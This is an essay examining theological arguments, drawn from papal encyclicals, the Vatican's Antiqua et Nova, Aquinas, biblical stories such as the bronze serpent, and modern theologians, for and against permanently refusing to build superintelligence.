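The charge of pride could apply even if superintelligence were safe, because the makers of a harmless and popular machine could still have wanted only glory. The objection therefore does not depend on consequences, but it is not clearly an objection to the machine itself. In John Paul II's terms, a desire for glory is normally an intention and not the object of the act. Jesus criticises people who give alms to win praise, but Christians do not take this as a reason to stop giving alms.

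The charge of pride does poorly on the overreach test. In 1225 the bishop of Beauvais, in northern France, began a cathedral whose choir would be the highest in the Gothic world, at about 48 metres. Part of it collapsed in 1284. His successors rebuilt it and in the sixteenth century added a tower of about 150 metres, which collapsed in 1573 after four years. A preacher could easily have compared the cathedral to Babel, yet the Church went on building tall cathedrals.

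Defenders can reply that some aims are too high for any human being, whatever their attitude. The bishop wanted a higher roof, whereas someone who sets out to make superintelligence wants something that outperforms every human at essentially everything, and feeling modest does not make that aim modest. On this view, the pride belongs after all to the object of the act, meaning what the builder sets out to do. Since human nature will not change, the prohibition would be permanent.

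This is the best version of the argument, but its defenders still have to say what makes the aim excessive. Believers already use cranes that are stronger than people and calculators that are faster. If we may build separate machines that surpass us at each task, defenders must explain why we may not build one that surpasses us at all of them. The most likely explanation is that only God should stand above humanity in wisdom, and that the builders would be putting something else there. But that explanation accuses the builders of idolatry rather than pride.

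### An idol that answers

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* discusses idolatry in paragraphs 104 to 107. It says that as society loses its connection with God, some people are tempted to turn to AI for meaning or fulfilment. It calls putting something humans have made in God's place idolatry, and says AI may be more seductive than the old idols. Psalm 115 mocks statues that have mouths but do not speak, whereas AI can speak, or at least gives the illusion of speaking. The document also refers to a scene in Revelation in which the image of a beast receives breath and talks.

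The biblical prophets mocked idols for being powerless, which would be harder to do with a superintelligence. Isaiah describes a carpenter who burns half a log to cook his dinner and prays to the other half, and Jeremiah compares idols to scarecrows in a cucumber field, which can do neither harm nor good. A superintelligence would be able to do both, and might, for example, give a sick woman the cure she asked for.

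The departments answer that AI is only "a pale reflection of humanity". People design it, supply its training material and keep it running, and it makes mistakes. Some of this would become less persuasive as the machines improved. The departments also quote the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is superior to the idol he makes because he has had life and it never has. That argument depends on life rather than performance, so it would still apply to a machine that outperformed everyone, as long as the machine was not alive.

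Paragraph 105 concludes that people who deify AI are really worshipping humanity, and so become slaves of their own work. A medieval story of the golem, the artificial man of Jewish legend, uses an inscription announcing God's death to make a similar point about admiration for human makers. As a remedy, paragraph 106 says that people must never ascribe undue worth to AI, which the departments still expect could serve the common good. This instruction is about how people regard the machine, so they can obey or disobey it only once the machine exists.

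People can rely on something without worshipping it. In *Of Idolatry*, Aquinas counts it as superstition to give any creature the worship that belongs to God alone, and he mentions sacrifices and games among the ways people did so. A patient who trusts a machine's diagnosis is not worshipping it in this sense. The Catholic Treasury Network, summarising the same part of the *Summa*, describes idolatry more broadly as ascribing "universal control and absolute power to a creature", and some hopes for superintelligence come close to that.

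In *Idolatry* (1992), the Israeli philosophers Moshe Halbertal and Avishai Margalit distinguish several meanings of the word. For the prophet Hosea, Israel is God's wife and has taken lovers, so idolatry is betrayal. Other biblical writers describe God as a king and idolaters as subjects who have given their loyalty to someone else. For the medieval philosopher Maimonides, idolatry was above all an error about what God is. Worshipping the right God in a forbidden way can also be idolatry. Modern writers extend the word to treating a limited good, such as the nation, as absolute.

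Idolatry in each of these senses requires a person to love, obey, believe or value something wrongly, so a superintelligence that nobody trusted or revered would not be an idol. People can also idolise a machine that does not exist. Someone who already expects superintelligence to abolish death and give life its meaning has made an idol of it in the modern sense, and a ban on building it would not change that.

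The idea of idolatry as disloyalty to God the king is the most useful to opponents of superintelligence, because they fear that people will hand over decisions to the machine until it rules them. But the Bible describes a case in which God permitted and regulated such disloyalty. When the Israelites asked the prophet Samuel for a human king, God said that they had rejected him as their king, but told Samuel to give them a king anyway. Deuteronomy forbids the king to collect too many horses, wives or silver, and requires him to keep a copy of the law and read it every day.

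### Making an idol and worshipping one

A defender of the argument can reply that the Ten Commandments prohibit making an idol as well as worshipping one. Exodus 20:4 forbids making a carved image, and the next verse forbids bowing down to it or serving it. Maimonides, in his code of Jewish law, rules that a person who makes an idol for himself deserves a flogging even if he never worships it. He also forbids making one for other people, and forbids certain human figures even as decoration. If making is a separate offence, an opponent of superintelligence does not have to prove that anyone will worship it.

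But the same God orders two golden cherubim for the lid of the ark, and Solomon's Temple had a basin standing on twelve bronze oxen. So the commandment cannot forbid every image, and Jews and Christians have long disagreed about which ones it does forbid. Muslim jurists have their own rules on images and on associating partners with God. Rules about visible shapes would also apply to the wrong machines, since they might forbid a stupid robot with a human face but not a superintelligence running in a warehouse full of processors, which has no shape.

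How a maker expects people to use a machine matters more. Aquinas discusses this in question 169 of the same part of the *Summa*, where he asks which craftsmen sin by practising their trade. He answers that a man who makes idols sins because nobody can use them without sinning, while a man who makes swords or arrows does not, because people can use them well or badly. He adds that if most people use a craft's products badly, the ruler should suppress the craft, even though it is not wrong in itself.

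Superintelligence does not belong with the idols in this scheme unless its maker offers it for worship. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, came close to this in the 2010s when he founded a church devoted to the idea of a godhead based on AI. But a hospital could use a superintelligence to design drugs without anyone sinning. Aquinas's ruler could still ban it if most people misused it, and lift the ban if they stopped.

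Most objections based on harm grow weaker as the machine gets safer and more useful, but the argument from idolatry grows stronger, because people are more likely to revere a machine that never lets them down. No safety engineer could remove this danger. The objection is still about consequences, since it depends on what people will do, but the harm is spiritual and the usual safeguards do not cover it.

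Money is the obvious comparison for the overreach test. Jesus says that nobody can serve both God and money, the letter to the Colossians calls greed idolatry, and Leo includes the idolatry of profit in his "Babel syndrome". Churches still use money despite these warnings. John Calvin wrote that human nature is "a perpetual factory of idols". If he was right, people deprived of one idol will soon make another, so his claim supports a ban less than it might seem to.

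Defenders of the idolatry argument have a good answer to the comparison with money, which is that a superintelligence could converse with people. A machine that knew each person's troubles and gave patient, excellent advice at any hour could replace prayer without anyone deciding to worship it. But designers have some control over this, since they could build a superintelligence that proves theorems for specialists and never converses with the public.

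### The bronze serpent

In the book of Numbers, the Israelites complain in the desert and God sends venomous snakes among them. Moses prays for them, and God tells him to make a serpent and set it on a pole. Moses makes it of bronze, and anyone bitten who looks at it lives. Centuries later the Israelites are burning incense to it, and King Hezekiah of Judah breaks it in pieces (2 Kings 18:4).

The bronze serpent is a better precedent than the golden calf for a believer who wants to renounce a useful object. Aaron made the calf to be worshipped, whereas the serpent was made at God's command and had saved lives. The Bible still praises King Hezekiah for destroying it. He could have locked it in a storeroom or put a guard on it, but he broke it up, and there is no record that anyone made another. On this reading, an object's good origins and past benefits are not reasons to keep it once people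 have begun to worship it.

The story of the bronze serpent gives less support to people who would never build superintelligence. God ordered the serpent to be made even though, on the usual view of his foreknowledge, he knew the Israelites would come to worship it. Hezekiah destroyed it only after that worship had begun, and he gave up little, since nothing in the text suggests that the serpent was still curing anyone. The Mishnah, the earliest code of rabbinic law, casts doubt on whether it ever had, explaining that the Israelites recovered when they looked upwards and submitted their hearts to God.

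Elsewhere in the Mishnah, people in Rome ask the Jewish elders why God does not destroy the idols if he dislikes them. The elders reply that he would if people worshipped only things the world did not need, but they also worship the sun, moon and stars, and God will not ruin his world because of fools. People will compare superintelligence to the sun if they think the world needs it, for example to cure cancer, and to the serpent if they think we can manage without it.

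Rabbinic tradition also credits Hezekiah with hiding a book of remedies, and reports that the sages approved. Rashi, the medieval commentator, explained that sick people had been recovering so quickly that illness no longer humbled them. Maimonides, who practised medicine, thought this absurd. He pointed out that a hungry man who eats bread is also curing himself, and nobody accuses him of failing to trust in God. His objection anticipated the overreach test by eight centuries, and it applies to any argument that a machine is wrong merely because it would make people feel less need to pray.

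Hezekiah was also able to destroy the serpent. If people waited to act until they were worshipping a superintelligence, they might by then depend on it for food and medicine, and it might be able to defend itself. An opponent can therefore argue for prohibiting the machine before anyone builds it. This is the strongest argument for a ban that draws on the serpent, and it would justify a conditional prohibition, lasting until people could be confident of getting rid of the machine if they had to. Engineers might one day prove that the off switch works, but the kings before Hezekiah had left the serpent alone, and it would be harder to show that worshippers would let anyone press the switch.

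## The image of God and human dignity

Genesis 1:26-27 says that God made human beings in his image, but it doesn't say what the image is. In Genesis 9:6, God forbids murder because he made human beings in his image. An opponent of superintelligence could also use the image to argue that God gave humanity a unique place in creation, that a machine that outperformed everyone at essentially every cognitive task would take that place, and that people must therefore never build one. Unlike the charge of pride, this argument doesn't depend on the builders' motives, and it would apply even to a safe and popular machine. Whether it succeeds depends on what the image of God is.

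Herzfeld (2002), in *Creating in Our Own Image*, sorts Christian interpretations of the image of God into three groups. In the first, the image is a capacity each person has, usually reason. In the second, it is the role of governing the earth on God's behalf. In the third, it is a relationship with God and other people.

### The image as a capacity

Most Christian writers before the Reformation associated the image of God with the intellect. Herzfeld, a computer scientist who also writes theology, traces this to the Greek philosophers, who thought reason was the most godlike human faculty and the one that separates us from other animals. *Does Artificial Intelligence Change Our Understanding of the Imago Dei?* (Theological Puzzles, 2022) lists recognising faces, summarising texts and playing chess as abilities that people once took for signs of human rationality and have since programmed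 into computers.

If the image of God is the human capacity to reason, a superintelligence would threaten it only if bearing the image meant reasoning better than any other being. People would have to give up the claim to be the cleverest creatures on earth, but they would still be able to reason, just as they could still see after the invention of the telescope.

The theologian Dorobantu (2022), in *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, says few of his colleagues now identify the image of God with an intellectual faculty. Theologians moved to the other two readings partly because biologists found at least rudimentary forms of most supposedly unique human abilities in other animals. He thinks Darwin helped theology in this way, and that AI may help it again.

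If the image of God is reason, a machine that really reasons might share it. Haecker, writing as a doctoral student at Cambridge, argued that machines may be made in the image of God. This possibility leads to a more serious objection than the one about humanity's rank. A superintelligence in God's image would have dignity, but its owners would expect to control it. That comes close to slavery, which John Paul II counts among the acts that no purpose can justify. The objection is intrinsic, so it would hold even if everyone benefited. However, it depends on the machine having a mind. It also would not apply to builders who meant to set their machine free, though opponents of superintelligence would not want that either.

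### The image as a role

The Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad compared the image of God to the statues that ancient kings put up in distant provinces to show who ruled there. Human beings, on his account, are God's statues, appointed to uphold his rule over the earth. A statue of a local ruler that came to light in Syria in 1979 has an inscription that refers to it with the Aramaic counterparts of both Hebrew words in Genesis, "image" and "likeness". Herzfeld reports that the find supports this kind of interpretation, which has dominated biblical scholarship. (Muslims have a related idea in the human being as God's vicegerent on earth.)

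The argument from dignity is strongest if the image of God lies in what humans do. Herzfeld observes that the fear of replacement comes from this reading, because a machine can take over what we do more easily than what we are. Dorobantu imagines a superintelligence that looks after the earth better than people have, which he thinks would not be difficult, given industrial farming and the warming climate. He asks whether such a machine would be a better image of God than we are.

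If the image of God is a role to which God appointed humans, a more capable machine would not displace them. An ambassador doesn't lose her post when a more talented diplomat comes along, because only her government can replace her. Dorobantu says that on this reading God's choosing them is what sets humans apart, and no machine could acquire that by performing well. But an ambassador can neglect her post, and Dorobantu expects people to hand power to machines willingly and gradually, for the sake of convenience.

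How much they would be neglecting depends on the type of machine. Dorobantu takes three types from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: an oracle that answers questions, a genie that carries out commands, and a sovereign that governs with an open-ended mandate. A believer could permanently reject the sovereign and still consult the oracle. The genie raises the opposite worry, since it would leave people in charge and give them far more power over nature. Herzfeld warns about the dangers of using AI to extend human dominion in this way, according to The Christian Century's review of her book on the subject.

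Dorobantu himself defends human uniqueness by enlarging the human role. He follows the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, for whom people are priests of creation, with the task of raising the world up to God. A machine could manage every farm and forest perfectly without doing this. Dorobantu distinguishes this task from the hope of futurists such as Ray Kurzweil and James Lovelock, who see humanity's role as bringing about machines that will fill the universe with intelligence. In his view, information is not spirit, and a universe full of computation would have no purpose without God's love for it. This defence may well rescue the doctrine, but it also removes a reason for banning superintelligence, because it places the image of God in a role that no machine could fill.

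In any case, it is hard to base everyone's dignity on the role. Herzfeld describes visiting a 93-year-old friend who could do very little for herself but who, Herzfeld says, was still in the image of God.

### The image as a relationship

The Swiss theologian Karl Barth held that the image of God is a relationship, first with God and then with one another, and not anything a human being is or does, or even the ability to have relationships. He started from God's words "Let us make", which he took as the speech of a God who is already a relationship between persons, and from the creation of human beings as "male and female". On this view, a more capable machine could not take the image from us, and Herzfeld concludes that people who share Barth's view need not fear replacement.

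Barth also gave four criteria for a real encounter, and Herzfeld applies them to AI. The two parties must look each other in the eye, which includes being open about themselves. They must speak and listen with mutual understanding, help each other, and do all of this gladly. She thinks a machine would need self-consciousness and free will to meet these criteria. Superintelligence is defined by performance, so it requires neither.

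Talking to the machine cannot settle the matter. When Herzfeld and Dorobantu wrote these articles, no computer had passed Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a humanlike character, judges took it for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute tests. Few theologians would conclude that GPT-4.5 meets Barth's criteria. Dorobantu is more cautious than most about the future, however. He says that we have no convincing theory of why people are conscious, and that until we have one it is unwise to declare that machines never will be.

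Dorobantu expects the difference between humans and intelligent machines to lie in vulnerability. People seek one another because they are mortal and incomplete, and they risk being hurt, while a program with backup copies risks very little. Dorobantu (2021), in *Human-Level, but Non-Humanlike*, had already argued that a machine could equal us in ability and remain quite unlike us, and Dorobantu (2024) considered what virtues such an "alien" creature could have. He also predicts that machines will be too coldly rational for relationships. This prediction looks weaker now that chatbots trained on human writing can be effusive, but a machine can sound warm without having anything to lose. He concludes that being like God "does not necessarily mean being more intelligent".

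The danger on this reading is that people may neglect God and one another for a machine's company, which Herzfeld calls idolatry. The Vatican gives a similar warning in paragraph 63 of *Antiqua et Nova*, but adds that AI can do good if it helps people make real connections. Lonely people have already turned to chatbots that are far from superintelligent, so a ban on superintelligence would not prevent most of this harm.

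Some theologians prefer not to choose between the three. In *The Imago Dei*, Xu (2026) proposes a "holistic" account. In this account, the image refers both to the stories of how God deals with people and how people treat each other, and to something in the whole person, body and soul, that moves them to continue those stories. A machine's superior performance would then be irrelevant to whether humans bear the image of God.

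### Thinking and performing

*Antiqua et Nova* also combines the three readings. It treats human intelligence as part of the divine image, but understands intelligence broadly enough to include caring for creation and loving other people. It takes from Aquinas a distinction between intellect, which grasps a truth inwardly, and reason, which works towards it in steps. Both belong to a person who has a body, grows up among others and wants to know what is true and good.

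Engineers use "intelligence" in a narrower sense when they describe AI. They judge a system by whether it produces suitable responses, however it produces them. In paragraph 12 the departments conclude that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but does not have "the ability to think". They say it works within a logical and mathematical framework and learns from data, whereas a person can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. Leo XIV draws a similar contrast in paragraph 99 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he discusses what AI lacks.

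Some of these differences may not last. A robot can have a body and sensors, and paragraph 32 of the note says only that AI "cannot currently" replicate moral discernment or form authentic relationships. In paragraph 34, the departments write that a person's worth does not come from skills or achievements, and that an unborn child, an unconscious patient and a suffering old person all have it in full. This claim about dignity is more durable because it doesn't depend on what machines can do.

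This creates a difficulty for Catholic opponents of superintelligence. According to Commonweal, the note's sharp distinction is an attempt to temper both hopes and fears about human-level AI. It does weaken the fear that AI will diminish us by outperforming us. If machines never truly think, they cannot compete with us at thinking. Even a machine that did think, and did it better than we do, would not lessen our dignity if dignity does not depend on performance. An opponent who insists that being outperformed does diminish us would have to accept that a brilliant surgeon has more dignity than her unconscious patient, which the departments deny.

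One response is to distinguish losing dignity from suffering an offence against it. A slave keeps his full dignity, and that is why slavery wrongs him. *Dignitas infinita* (2024), from the Vatican's doctrinal department, separates the ontological dignity that every person has by existing from other kinds, including social dignity, which depends on living conditions, and existential dignity, which a person lacks when they cannot find their life worth living. A superintelligence could not take away ontological dignity, but it could greatly damage social and existential dignity by leaving people poor, powerless or without purpose. This objection is serious, but it is about consequences, and most of it does not apply in the safe case.

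Another response to the difficulty starts from the claim that caused it, that machines have no mind. If so, people who let a machine govern them are obeying nobody. A human judge who sends a man to prison, by contrast, can explain herself to him and be ashamed if she was wrong. Paragraph 39 of *Antiqua et Nova* says that only the human being is a moral agent, and paragraph 44 requires that ultimate responsibility stay with human decision-makers. So if machines don't think, we have more reason to worry about being ruled by them, even though we have less reason to worry about being outperformed.

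Keeping a human formally in charge might not be enough. Suppose a hospital's superintelligence is right far more often than any doctor. A doctor will usually harm the patient by overruling it, but if she never does, she is only signing forms. This problem would remain even if the machine were safe and obedient, so it is a better argument for permanent renunciation than the one about rank. But people already follow experts they can't check, and we don't usually say that a patient who trusts her pharmacist has given up responsibility for her life. She still decides whether a painful treatment is worth another year of life, and a machine that knew more medicine would not have to decide that for her.

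### "Must never be replaced or surpassed"

In paragraph 126 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo writes that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". This phrase sounds more like a permanent ban on superintelligence than any other in the encyclical, and it can reasonably be read as one.

He says "never" and attaches no condition, unlike the Statement on Superintelligence. He also says "or surpassed", which he would not have needed to add to "replaced" if he were worried only about machines taking people's place. "Surpass" is the usual word for what a superintelligence would do. *Antiqua et Nova* uses it to explain the term, and Paolo Benanti, in *Transformer*, describes the pursuit of superintelligence as an effort "to surpass the faculties that define our species". A Catholic could reasonably conclude from these texts that nobody may build such a machine.

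The case against starts with the subject of the sentence, which is humanity, not human skill. Machines surpassed us at arithmetic long ago, and *Antiqua et Nova* accepts that they now supersede people in data analysis and some kinds of medical diagnosis. Leo can hardly mean that machines must never surpass us at particular tasks. He might mean that no machine may surpass us at everything at once, but he would then need to explain why that is forbidden when surpassing us at each task is allowed. More probably he means that nobody should treat humanity as a stage to leave behind. Transhumanists often speak of humanity this way, and the encyclical discusses their hopes in relation to grace.

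On this reading, "must never" can still have a point even though Leo thinks that no machine could equal a human being in worth. Rules about dignity often work this way. "Nobody must ever be treated as property" is a sensible rule even though nobody really is property, because people can act as if others were.

The context is also evidence against reading the passage as a ban. Three paragraphs later, Leo returns to his contrast between Babel and Nehemiah as two ways of building. A pope who wanted to forbid an entire line of research would probably name it, describe the forbidden act and repeat the prohibition. Five months after signing the encyclical, Leo still wrote about rejecting applications of AI "when necessary".

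Leo's sentence does permanently rule out deliberately building a successor to humanity, even one that would treat us gently. The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines our "mind children" and predicted, in a passage that Herzfeld quotes, that robots "could displace us from existence". The sentence alone does not forbid a laboratory from building a tool to cure disease, although a Catholic might still expect the tool to end up replacing people.

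### Angels and clever children

Catholics already believe that some creatures surpass humanity. Their Catechism says that angels surpass all visible creatures in perfection, and Aquinas argues in his *Summa* that angels are more in the image of God than we are, as far as intellect goes, because their minds are more perfect. He does not think this insults us, and he says that human beings resemble God more closely in a few secondary respects. For example, one human being comes from another, as God the Son comes from God the Father.

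Computers are not much like the angels Aquinas described, which do not reason step by step but see the conclusion in the premises at once. *Artificial Intelligence and Thomistic Angelology* therefore argues that nothing can bridge the gap between computers and angels, and recommends the gifts of the Holy Spirit to anyone who wants to know things as angels do. But this difference makes the comparison more awkward for opponents of superintelligence. If the existence of real minds far above ours does not lessen our dignity, a machine that merely produces better answers should not lessen it either. Haselager (2024), in *From Angels to Artificial Agents?*, compares people with animals, angels and AI, and suggests that our pride in being the smartest species may not mean very much.

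A Christian can consistently hold that a hostile superintelligence would not affront human dignity but could still ruin us. Aquinas thought that the fallen angels had kept their natural intelligence, so that demons, like angels, are cleverer than humans. The philosopher Jagannathan (2024) discusses the comparison with AI in *On angels, demons, and artificial intelligence*.

Opponents reply that God made angels and gave them their place, while engineers have no authority to put anything above humanity. This is a fair point, since the existence of angels doesn't give anyone permission to build one. But the objection then shifts from the claim that a superior intelligence would diminish us to the claim that its builders would exceed their authority, which is closer to the charge of pride.

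Parents also produce children who outshine them. The mother of the great mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss could hardly read, and nobody thinks that his genius was an indignity to her. An opponent can answer that Gauss was human, so he surpassed his mother without surpassing humanity. In *Begotten or Made?* (1984), a book about reproductive technology, the Anglican theologian Oliver O'Donovan argued that what we beget shares our nature, while what we make is a product of our will and is at our disposal. By that standard, Moravec's "mind children" are not children. Still, the superior intelligence of angels, who are not human, does not insult us, and neither does that of Gauss, who came from humans. Anyone who thinks that a superior intelligence would be an insult if it were non-human and also came from humans has to explain why.

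The better reply is that a superintelligence that governed us would leave nobody responsible for the decisions. In Aquinas's account, an angel can enlighten a person's mind or put a thought in it but cannot force the will, so a man with a guardian angel still makes his own decisions and answers for them. When grown children take over from their parents, the responsibility passes to another human being. The loss of human responsibility is a strong reason never to let a machine govern, but it doesn't count against a superintelligence that only gave advice, as a guardian angel does. The same objection applies to a much less intelligent program that decides without appeal who receives a pension or who stays in prison.

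## Laudato Si' and the refusal of technical power for its own sake

A hospital or a court can come to follow a machine without anyone deciding that it should. In his environmental encyclical *Laudato Si'*, Francis (2015) held that whole societies already follow their technology in this way. He blames a habit of mind he calls the technocratic paradigm (paragraphs 101 to 136). People who have it see the world as shapeless material they can master with the right method, and assume that any gain in power is progress.

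Francis writes that people have always changed nature, but that they used to accept what it offered and now try to extract everything possible. He objects to this habit, not to tools or to changing nature. It has spread well beyond mines and farms to the wider economy, where, he says, people accept every technology that promises a profit and think little about whom it might hurt.

In paragraph 107 Francis denies that technological products are neutral, because they create a framework that shapes how people live, often to suit powerful groups. For example, planners put suburban shops and schools miles apart because they expected everyone to drive, so a family without a car now struggles to buy food, even though no law requires them to own one. Francis concludes that choices which look merely practical are "decisions about the kind of society we want to build". This is a reason to think hard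 before accepting a technology, but it doesn't show which ones to reject, since water pipes also shape how people live and almost everyone is better off for them.

Pope Francis is more worried about power. He writes in paragraphs 104 and 105 that nuclear energy, biotechnology and computing have given the people with the knowledge and money to use them dominance over everyone else. Human responsibility has not kept pace, he argues, so we "stand naked and exposed" before our own power, without an ethics or a culture able to set limits. In paragraph 114 he says that we need to slow down, though nobody is suggesting a return to the Stone Age. People could in principle acquire the ethics they lack, so the warning by itself supports delaying superintelligence rather than never building it.

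### Guardini's reluctant yes

Francis took much of this from Romano Guardini (1885–1968), an Italian-born priest who taught philosophy in Germany. De Gaal (2019), in *Laudato Si and Pope Francis Hero*, counts six mentions of Guardini in the encyclical and reports that Francis once planned to write his doctoral dissertation on Guardini. The quotations come from *The End of the Modern World* (1950). In paragraph 108, Francis quotes Guardini's claim that technology advances for the sake of power, "a lordship over all", rather than for profit or human well-being.

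Guardini had begun writing about machines in the 1920s, when he visited his mother near Lake Como and saw factories going up. He noticed that people on a traditional boat have to attend to the wind and water, which no longer have power over a steamer. The change made him sad. But in *Letters from Lake Como (II)*, he admitted that the factories brought work and bread, and allowed people to stay who would otherwise have emigrated. When he explained his feelings to a local man, the man lost his temper and accused him of wanting the region to stay poor for the sake of his romantic needs. Guardini conceded that the man was right.

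In *Man and Technique*, another passage from the letters, Guardini concludes that something historically new is happening and that "we must say yes to it", though he knows what will be lost. He tells his readers not to oppose the new in order to save a beautiful world that is bound to perish. Anyone who relies on Guardini to oppose superintelligence therefore has to explain why people should refuse it when he accepted the factories.

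The French Protestant thinker Jacques Ellul offers more support to someone who opposes ever building superintelligence. Singbo's *Philosophical and Theological Contributions by Romano Guardini and Jacques Ellul* compares the two men's accounts of technological power. Guardini wanted people to gain "power over power", the ability to govern their own strength. Ellul recommended "nonpower", choosing not to do something one is able to do. Refusing forever to build superintelligence would be nonpower on an enormous scale. But Ellul himself relied on printing to publish dozens of books, so someone who accepts nonpower still has to decide which powers to give up.

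### From the climate to AI

In *Laudate Deum*, a shorter text on the climate that ranks below an encyclical, Francis (2023) extended his criticism to AI. He writes in paragraph 21 that AI and other recent innovations start from the idea of "a human being with no limits", whose abilities technology can expand for ever. He calls the wish to increase human power "beyond anything imaginable" an obsession that turns the world from a gift into a slave. In paragraph 24 he adds that not every increase in power is progress for humanity, and mentions the atomic bomb.

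This description is unfair to AI in general. A meteorologist who trains a program to predict a storm's path knows that people have limits, and wants to warn them in time for that reason. It fits superintelligence better, at least for those promoters who hope to fill the universe with intelligence. But Francis mentions AI only in passing, and in paragraph 28 he asks people to rethink the meaning and limits of human power without naming any technology they should give up.

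Leo XIV discusses the technocratic paradigm in paragraphs 92 to 96 of his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, and again in paragraphs 104, 112 and 113. The third chapter, "Technology and Dominance", opens with a section on the paradigm and digital power, but the first heading under "Artificial intelligence" calls AI "a valuable tool". Leo also gives his own reason for denying that technology is neutral, writing that it "takes on the characteristics of those who devise, finance, regulate and use it" (quoted in Global Sisters Report, 2026). If he is right, better makers and regulators could give technology a better character.

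His warning against making intelligence absolute is more useful to opponents of superintelligence. Making intelligence absolute means treating it as good whatever purpose it serves, which is wrong because intelligence can serve evil purposes, as a clever torturer's does. Superintelligence is defined by performance alone, so a laboratory could build it without benefiting anyone.

### The case for refusing

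Neither pope concludes that nobody should ever build superintelligence. An opponent could nevertheless use their texts to argue for that conclusion.

1. Intelligence and control are good when they serve other goods, such as love and justice, and nobody should treat them as the highest goods.
2. People who try to build superintelligence treat them as the highest goods.
3. Care and responsibility grow within human limits, and superintelligence would remove those limits.
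4. A technology rules any society that cannot decline it, and a society that could not decline superintelligence could hardly decline anything.
5. Therefore people should refuse to build superintelligence.

Few believers would deny that intelligence ought to serve something else, but it is harder to show that everyone trying to build superintelligence disagrees. A woman who wants a superintelligence to cure her daughter's leukaemia, and who would lose interest in it if an ordinary drug worked, does not treat intelligence as the highest good. A defender of the religious argument can answer that she needs only a machine that is good at biology, and that people who set out to build one that outperforms everyone at everything want capability first and will decide later what to do with it. But people often acquire a general ability before they know how they will use it. Children learn to read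 without a list of books, and engineers wired towns for electricity before anyone sold a domestic refrigerator. Francis includes electricity among the advances in which it is right to rejoice.

Taking the project away from companies would answer only some of the criticism. Governments could build a superintelligence under the rules of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results available. Shareholders would then make nothing from it, and no small group would own the knowledge. This would answer Francis's complaints about profit and partly answer his fear of a powerful few. It would not satisfy Guardini, who thought that technologists were after power in the first place. The abuses of technical power that Francis lists in paragraph 104 include the atomic bombs, Nazism and Communism, none of which was a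 commercial venture.

Guardini's claim about motives is too sweeping, though. The scientists who held the insulin patent sold it to the University of Toronto in 1923 for a dollar each. The charge of seeking power for its own sake would not apply to a public project run in the same spirit, even if it produced the same machine as a project motivated by greed.

The defender may reply that people with good intentions can still desire control. Hanby's *The Gospel of Creation and the Technocratic Paradigm* begins with the Canadian philosopher George Grant's remark that when we try to think about modern technology, we use forms of thought that already belong to it. The Statement on Superintelligence may be an example. Its signatories make control part of the test for lifting the ban, yet a perfectly controlled superintelligence would be the technocratic paradigm's greatest success. On this reading,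 the objection still applies if superintelligence is safe, and may even be stronger.

But a diabetic who uses insulin to control her blood sugar isn't making an idol of control. Hanby argues that people reduce nature to a mere instrument because they fail to grasp that human beings are creatures. A person can control a great deal and still remember that she is a creature. The criticism applies to what people think control is for, so, like the charge of pride, it doesn't apply to builders who think rightly about that.

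### Limits worth keeping

Leo writes that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". He believes people learn compassion and generosity, and come to worship God, through their limits. He also says that a person's mistake, unlike an algorithm's, can bring about profound change.

Some limits, however, are terrible. In 1800 about two in five of the world's children died before the age of five, and although grief may have made some of their parents kinder, no pope wants a return to such losses. Francis is grateful that technology has remedied evils "which used to harm and limit human beings". Anyone making this argument therefore needs to say which limits are worth keeping. The most plausible candidate is our need for one another, and a superintelligence would not remove that merely by existing. A father would still have to get up at night for his baby, unless he left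 the baby to a machine.

Being able to leave the baby to a machine might itself change what he does. Someone who sits with a dying neighbour because she would otherwise be alone knows that it matters whether he comes. If a tactful and tireless machine would sit with her anyway, he may find it easier to stay at home. This loss could happen even if the machine were safe, beneficial and fairly shared, so it adds to the usual list of harms. But it still depends on how people use the machine, and they could keep it out of the sickroom while letting it work in the laboratory.

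### Whether Francis opposed progress

Some readers distrust the praise of limits in *Laudato Si'*. R. R. Reno, editor of the American religious magazine *First Things*, called it perhaps the most anti-modern encyclical since the *Syllabus of Errors*, Pius IX's 1864 list of condemned modern opinions. The environmental writers Mark Lynas, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger titled their response "A Pope Against Progress". The angry man at Lake Como had made the most serious form of this complaint ninety years earlier, when he pointed out that the poor suffer for other people's love of simplicity.

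The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, defended the pope by arguing that he rejects a particular modern philosophy of technology, not modernity or science. *Romano Guardini's Vision*, in The American Conservative, offers a different defence, that Guardini judged an age by how far it let human dignity develop rather than by its income or life expectancy. The second defence is weaker because a shorter life leaves less time for that development.

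The encyclical supports *The New Atlantis*. In paragraphs 102 and 103, Francis praises steam engines, railways, aeroplanes, modern medicine and robotics, and asks who can deny the beauty of an aircraft or a skyscraper. So an argument from *Laudato Si'* overreaches if it condemns technical power in general.

Francis's treatment of genetically modified crops shows how he handles a disputed technology. He says in paragraph 133 that a general judgement is difficult because the cases vary. He finds no conclusive proof that modified cereals harm people, but he objects that land has often passed into fewer hands after their introduction. He asks for independent research and a debate that includes farmers, consumers and people who live near sprayed fields. In paragraph 131 he says that nobody should prevent gifted scientists from using their talents "for the service of others". Applying this method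 to superintelligence would probably lead to regulation, or to a conditional prohibition if the danger were great enough.

Francis does recognise some absolute limits. In paragraph 136 he criticises environmentalists who want limits on research but accept experiments on living human embryos. He appeals to the inalienable worth of a human being, whom the experimenter harms directly. He does not identify a comparable wrong in building superintelligence in his account of the technocratic paradigm.

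### Declining a technology

Francis seems to contradict himself about whether people can refuse technology. In paragraph 108 he calls it "inconceivable" nowadays to use technology as a mere instrument, and says doing without it is difficult. In paragraph 112 he says we have the freedom to limit and direct it, and mentions cooperatives of small producers that choose cleaner methods. He may mean that refusal is very hard for one person and easier for a group.

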